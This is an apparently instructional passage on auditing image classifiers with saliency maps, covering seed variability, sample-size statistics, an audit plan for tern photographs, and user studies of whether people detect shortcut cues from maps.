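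*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP explanations from equally good models on five public datasets. The explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 samples and became more alike as the number of samples increased. The figure of 128 may not carry over to localisation maps, but the warden's sixty photographs are well below it.

The most extreme case comes from *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026), which trained networks to recognise heat-stressed corals from 13 samples with about 90,000 molecular measurements each, and used gradients to select the most important measurements. When only the seed changed, the selections overlapped hardly more than random ones would, scoring 0.00 to 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. When only the training samples changed, the scores were 0.13 to 0.30. The selections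 thus depended mostly on the random starting weights, even though the networks classified the corals well above chance, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee a repeatable explanation. A fine-tuned image network should give more repeatable selections, because these networks had no pretraining and barely moved from their starting weights before the selection.

### How many seeds

Published work often uses three seeds, but these give very wide confidence intervals. With *s* seeds whose results have a standard deviation *SD*, the 95% interval for the mean is the mean ± *t* × *SD*/√*s*, where *t* is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The margin is about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of an image classifier whose accuracies varied by less than 0.4 percentage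 points between seeds. The mean difference between two of them was 0.03 points, but with three seeds the 95% interval ran from −1.8 to 1.7.

The spread can be much larger when there is little data for adaptation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) retrained an object detector with three seeds on each of eight datasets. The standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. This percentage was no smaller on datasets with more test images.

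Networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights. The standard deviation of their accuracies was at most half a percentage point, yet at least two networks gave different answers for up to about half of the test images. That share rises with the number of networks compared, so it would be lower for five. Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages maps over several networks also report how much the maps differ, for example by showing how often each region is among the hottest.

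### An audit plan for three terns

Suppose the warden adds the Arctic tern, which also closely resembles the common tern, and has 60 photographs of each of the three species, 40 for training and 20 for testing. The 20 test photographs of each species show 20 different birds, and no training photographs show those birds or come from the same outings.

Before training, the warden writes down what the audit is meant to test and which result would count as a failure. One hypothesis might be that, for each species, the map's heat is mainly on the bird in more than 75% of photographs. For other hypotheses, the warden would name particular cues, such as lettering, reeds or a tint, and the edit that will test each one.

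The sample size limits which targets make sense. The lower end of the Wilson interval exceeds 75% only if at least 19 of the 20 maps pass, and the upper end falls below 75% only if 11 or fewer do. With 12 to 18 passes, the interval includes 75%, so the true pass rate could be on either side of it. A target of 90% can't be confirmed with 20 maps, because even if all of them pass, the lower limit is only 84%. Raising that limit above 90% would take 35 photographs, all with maps that pass.

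The warden also fixes the mapping method, the layer and the number of training steps, and rehearses the audit with a planted cue. Victor did not fix the number of steps in earlier versions of his paper, and had to withdraw their main claims as a result. He had chosen when to stop training by checking a validation set that contained a single sample, so the standard method was always judged after one training step and looked useless. With equal training, it did about as well as the method he had proposed to replace it.

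The main network, the one the warden intends to use, trains on all 120 training photographs. Four more networks train on the same photographs with different seeds. Another five use the main network's seed, but each leaves out a different fifth of the training birds. This keeps the effect of the seed mostly separate from the effect of the photographs. The effect of the photographs will look smaller than it is, because any two of these last five training sets share three quarters of their photographs.

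The warden maps all 60 test photographs, including those that the main network gets wrong. Each photograph needs two difference maps with *γ* = 1, which compare the true species with each of the other two in turn. The maps always start from the true species, not the predicted one, so that the choice of map does not reveal the prediction. A photograph passes only if the heat is mainly on the bird in both maps.

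Two people separately judge 240 maps in random order, without knowing what the network predicted. Of these, 120 are the real maps, and 120 show the same photographs but come from a network fine-tuned on shuffled labels. At 15 seconds per map, this takes each person an hour. If 18 of 20 real maps pass but 16 of the 20 shuffled-label maps also pass, the real maps highlight the bird mostly because it is in the middle of the picture.

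The readers' agreement also needs a correction for chance. Suppose each reader passes 50 of the 60 photographs and they agree on 54, or 90%. If they had each chosen their 50 at random, they would be expected to agree on (50/60)² + (10/60)², or about 72%, of the photographs. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement corrected for chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.64, which is less impressive than 90% agreement. The written plan should also state that the warden counts a photograph as a fail when the readers disagree about it.

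A computer calculates the foreground share for all ten networks, and the warden reports the spread over seeds separately from the spread over training sets. Five networks and 20 photographs make 100 maps of a species, but the maps show only 20 birds, so an interval that treated them as 100 independent results would be far too narrow.

The warden also reports each species separately. Suppose 20, 20 and 14 maps pass out of 20 for each species. Together that is 54 out of 60, with an interval of 80% to 95%, but the interval for the third species alone is 48% to 85%. Pooling also hid a difference in the new-hospital study. When all medical findings were pooled, the DenseNet's heat appeared equally concentrated on the chest at the old hospital and at one of the new ones. When the findings were analysed separately, the heat was less concentrated at the new hospital for five of the six. The pooled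 figure didn't show this because the hospitals had different mixtures of findings.

Testing many combinations of species and cue makes a chance finding more likely. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* used the Holm correction to account for this. With six tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first *p*-value that fails to meet its threshold.

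The table shows what the warden could then claim.

| Result for one species | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 photographs pass | The main network's heat is mainly on the bird in 84–100% of similar photographs. It may still be using a tint or the bird's size. |
| 18 of 20 pass | The share is 70–97%, so the 75% target is neither met nor missed. |
| 11 of 20 pass | The share is 34–74%, and the hypothesis fails. |
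| No map marks lettering | Lettering would be hot in at most 16% of similar photographs. This is informative only if the rehearsal showed that the maps mark lettering. |
| 3 of 20 maps mark lettering | The network may rely on lettering. The warden needs to erase it and compare the logits. |
| An edit to a cue shifts the logits much more than a control edit | The network relies on the cue, whatever the maps look like. |
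| The main network passes, but several others fail | The result applies only to the main network, and the warden has to repeat the audit after retraining. |

The warden may well notice something in the maps that was not on the list, such as heat on the posts where many of the Arctic terns sit. Such discoveries are one of the best reasons for making maps. But the warden cannot confirm an idea with the same 20 photographs it came from, and has to test it on photographs of other birds.

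## What people conclude from the maps

The audit plan for the terns relies on two people judging each map correctly. Several research teams have tested how well people do this by showing maps to volunteers and recording their conclusions about the network.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known demonstration comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), whose paper *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of a pretrained Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

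Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten test photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

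At least 13 students named the snow only the second time they were asked, which is far too many to put down to chance. But there was no control group, and the students may have noticed the snow because they looked harder when asked again about the same ten photographs. Both of the classifier's errors were clues that it relied on snow. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have reduced trust in a good one as well.

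*Two4Two* (2021) criticises this lack of a baseline and uses a simple one, a grid of images sorted by the network's score, with no maps. Thirty participants judged from the grid which patterns the network had learned. The warden could similarly sort the test photographs by the difference between the two logits. If all the photographs at one end showed reeds, the warden would have reason to suspect, without a map, that the network was relying on them.

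### The same task with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky task with 242 online workers in eight groups. In each of three rounds, each person studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf did not help. Six groups saw different kinds of map with the examples, one saw no maps, and one saw a control map that marked visually striking areas without using the network.

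Two further experiments, with about 240 people each, used harder pairs. One pair was two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, and the other was the kit fox and the red fox, which a ResNet-50 often confused. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's answer, averaged over the three rounds, for five of the eight groups.

| Shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
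|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Maps did help people in the husky task, and Grad-CAM helped the most. For the foxes, no method did significantly better than showing no map.

Colin and colleagues attribute this to the familiar limit that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In their experiments, the maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. This correlation rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways, such as the network. The leaves also complicate it, since they are hard to tell apart and maps still helped. The gains there were significant for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are fine enough to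 show veins and leaf edges, but not for Grad-CAM.

For the terns, this suggests that people would learn quite a lot from Grad-CAM maps if the network used reeds or sand, but would learn little about which property of the bill it used.

### When nobody mentions the cue

Adebayo and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they ran a 200-person study alongside their tests of planted tags, stripes and blur. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave their reasons. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told a random half of the participants in advance that the classifier might rely on an accidental cue.

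Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings. "Faulty" means the classifier relied on a planted cue.

| Shown to participants | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
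| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only people who rejected the faulty classifier were those who knew about possible cues and had TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned about the cues.

The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the maps. Unwarned people with SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a 3, while those with only the predictions gave it a 4, a difference the study reports as statistically significant. The maps made people more hesitant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is undecided about a faulty classifier may well deploy it. The medians also look noisy, since warned people who saw only predictions preferred the faulty classifier to the sound one.

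### How both results can hold

The husky task made the cue very easy to find. There were only two classes, and snow is large and familiar. In two of the ten photographs, the snow didn't fit the usual pattern, and the classifier got both wrong. The students also had to say how they thought the classifier worked, and then got a second try. Nearly half of them had suspected the background before they saw an explanation, so for many the explanation confirmed what they already thought.

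In the dog study, the cue accompanied one breed out of ten, and people had to decide on a recommendation, which they could do without looking for a mechanism. SmoothGrad's speckled maps may also be harder to read than LIME's patches. In Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, people with SmoothGrad maps did better than those without maps, but worse than those with Grad-CAM maps.

People who knew about possible cues still gave the faulty classifier a 3 when they had SmoothGrad maps, so prior suspicion was not enough. TCAV probably worked better for them because it gives each concept a separate score, so someone who has heard about tags can look up the score for tags. With a map, the reader has to recognise the cue in the highlighted areas and then decide that it matters.

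Reeds behind every Forster's tern would be much like the snow. Grey light on the feathers would be closer to the blur.

### What maps draw attention away from

Maps may even make colour and lighting harder to notice. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC and recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in another seven. For each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw maps of those examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

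People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.045). Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

Participants also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues separated features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, from general ones, such as background, colour, contrast and lighting. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who didn't. For the horses, people without maps named background and colour more often.

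Nobody knew which features the network used, so the study can't show that the people with maps were wrong. Some of the shift is also unavoidable, because someone who can name only three features and picks the ears, legs and tail can't also name the lighting. But the same thing could happen in an audit. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps might prime people to neglect properties that no map can highlight. The warden's readers could guard against this by writing down what they notice about colour and light in the photographs before they open any maps.

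### Choosing between networks

An auditor may also want to use maps to choose between two networks. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, fine-tuned one ResNet-18 to detect buses and trains. They fine-tuned another on mislabelled data, in which all the photographs labelled "bus or train" showed cars, vans or trucks. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions, then judged which network was better for various situations and photographs. In another task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the first network's answer.

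The 43 participants all had some machine-learning experience. One group worked without maps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an artificial "oracle" map, either with the examples only or with the test questions too. The oracle map was designed to reveal the correct answer when participants had to choose a network.

No group did significantly better than the group without maps, which chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Grad-CAM users scored 68.6% when they had maps only with the examples and 66.7% when they had them throughout. Even people with the oracle map scored only 75.6%. People who had SmoothGrad maps throughout scored 48.9%, which was just short of significantly worse after a correction for multiple tests.

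With about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The published margins of about ten percentage points roughly match those calculated by treating all of a group's answers as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Blurring never changed a "no bus or train" answer to "yes" in any way that mattered for the task. Of the participants without maps, 83.3% described this pattern.

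Only 12.5% of the people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps noticed the simple pattern. Some of the Grad-CAM users instead offered more elaborate theories, such as ones about the vehicle's angle. Im and colleagues take this as some evidence that explanations can make people miss simple patterns. They did not test shortcuts, and they list spurious correlations among the cases that still need study.

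### Good scores and useful maps

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested whether the maps that do best on mathematical measures also help people most. They analysed answers from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps, estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 was on that class, and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

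Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures, but people with Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy best. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They also made fewer errors about individual photographs than LIME users (37% against about 40%), but their advantage over guided backpropagation users was not significant.

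These differences are small, and because no group worked without maps, the study shows which maps were better but not whether any of them helped. It also suggests that people can't tell whether a map is useful by how it feels to use. Trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups, even though guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation tests of 2018. After two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with maps.

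Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also found that automatic scores were a poor guide to how well people and a network performed together. When telling dog breeds apart, people with maps and the network's help did worse than the network alone. The participants were classifying dogs rather than auditing a network, but this is another case in which maps did not help with similar classes.

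### Biased face recognition

The study closest to an audit for hidden bias is *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025). It compared a fair face-recognition network, trained on a balanced set of artificial faces, with two biased ones. The training data for one biased network showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, and the data for the other showed light-skinned faces only from the front. Forty participants each made 32 comparisons between networks, using maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

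Participants chose the fair network over the one with the restricted dark-skinned faces 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. They chose the biased network with the restricted light-skinned faces over the fair one 58.1% of the time (*p* = 0.005). The same 40 people made all the choices, so the second result is probably less certain than its *p*-value suggests. Still, there is no sign that the maps helped, and participants' confidence was not reliably related to which network was fair.

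This bias has no obvious place on a map. Both a fair and a biased network would presumably put heat on the face.

### Readers whom nobody has tested

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of people using such maps. Of the 47 that also tested people without maps, 55.3% found that maps helped on at least one measure, 70.2% found no effect on at least one, and 29.8% found that maps made people do worse on at least one. When the task was to judge the network, maps usually helped only with its wrong predictions, which is another reason for the warden to include the misclassified terns.

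Few of these studies resemble the warden's audit. Only three asked people directly to report whether a network relied on an artefact, and one of those was the husky demonstration. About 18% used classes that are easy to confuse, and only about 9% recruited experts in the subject of the images. A newer pilot, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), used the CUB birds and included Grad-CAM among its four methods. But its 33 participants judged which predictions were correct, and a prediction can be correct because of a shortcut.

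None of the studies described here tested specialists auditing a network fine-tuned on their own small collection. The warden might do better than the volunteers. Someone who took the photographs may remember that most of the Forster's terns came from one overcast afternoon, and can spend days on the maps, whereas most volunteers had less than an hour. But the warden also expects to see heat on the bill and would like the classifier to pass. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested Grad-CAM and three other methods, participants who were given explanations generally believed the predictions were correct. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, which could be stronger in someone who built the classifier.

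It is also unknown whether people read difference maps better than ordinary ones, or whether seeing maps from several seeds makes them more cautious. A direct test would need many specialists, each with their own collection. In half of the collections, a colleague would secretly plant a cue before fine-tuning, and the specialists would then use maps to decide which networks to reject. If the true rejection rates were 80% for faulty networks and 40% for sound ones, the study would need about 23 networks of each kind, each from a different collection, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
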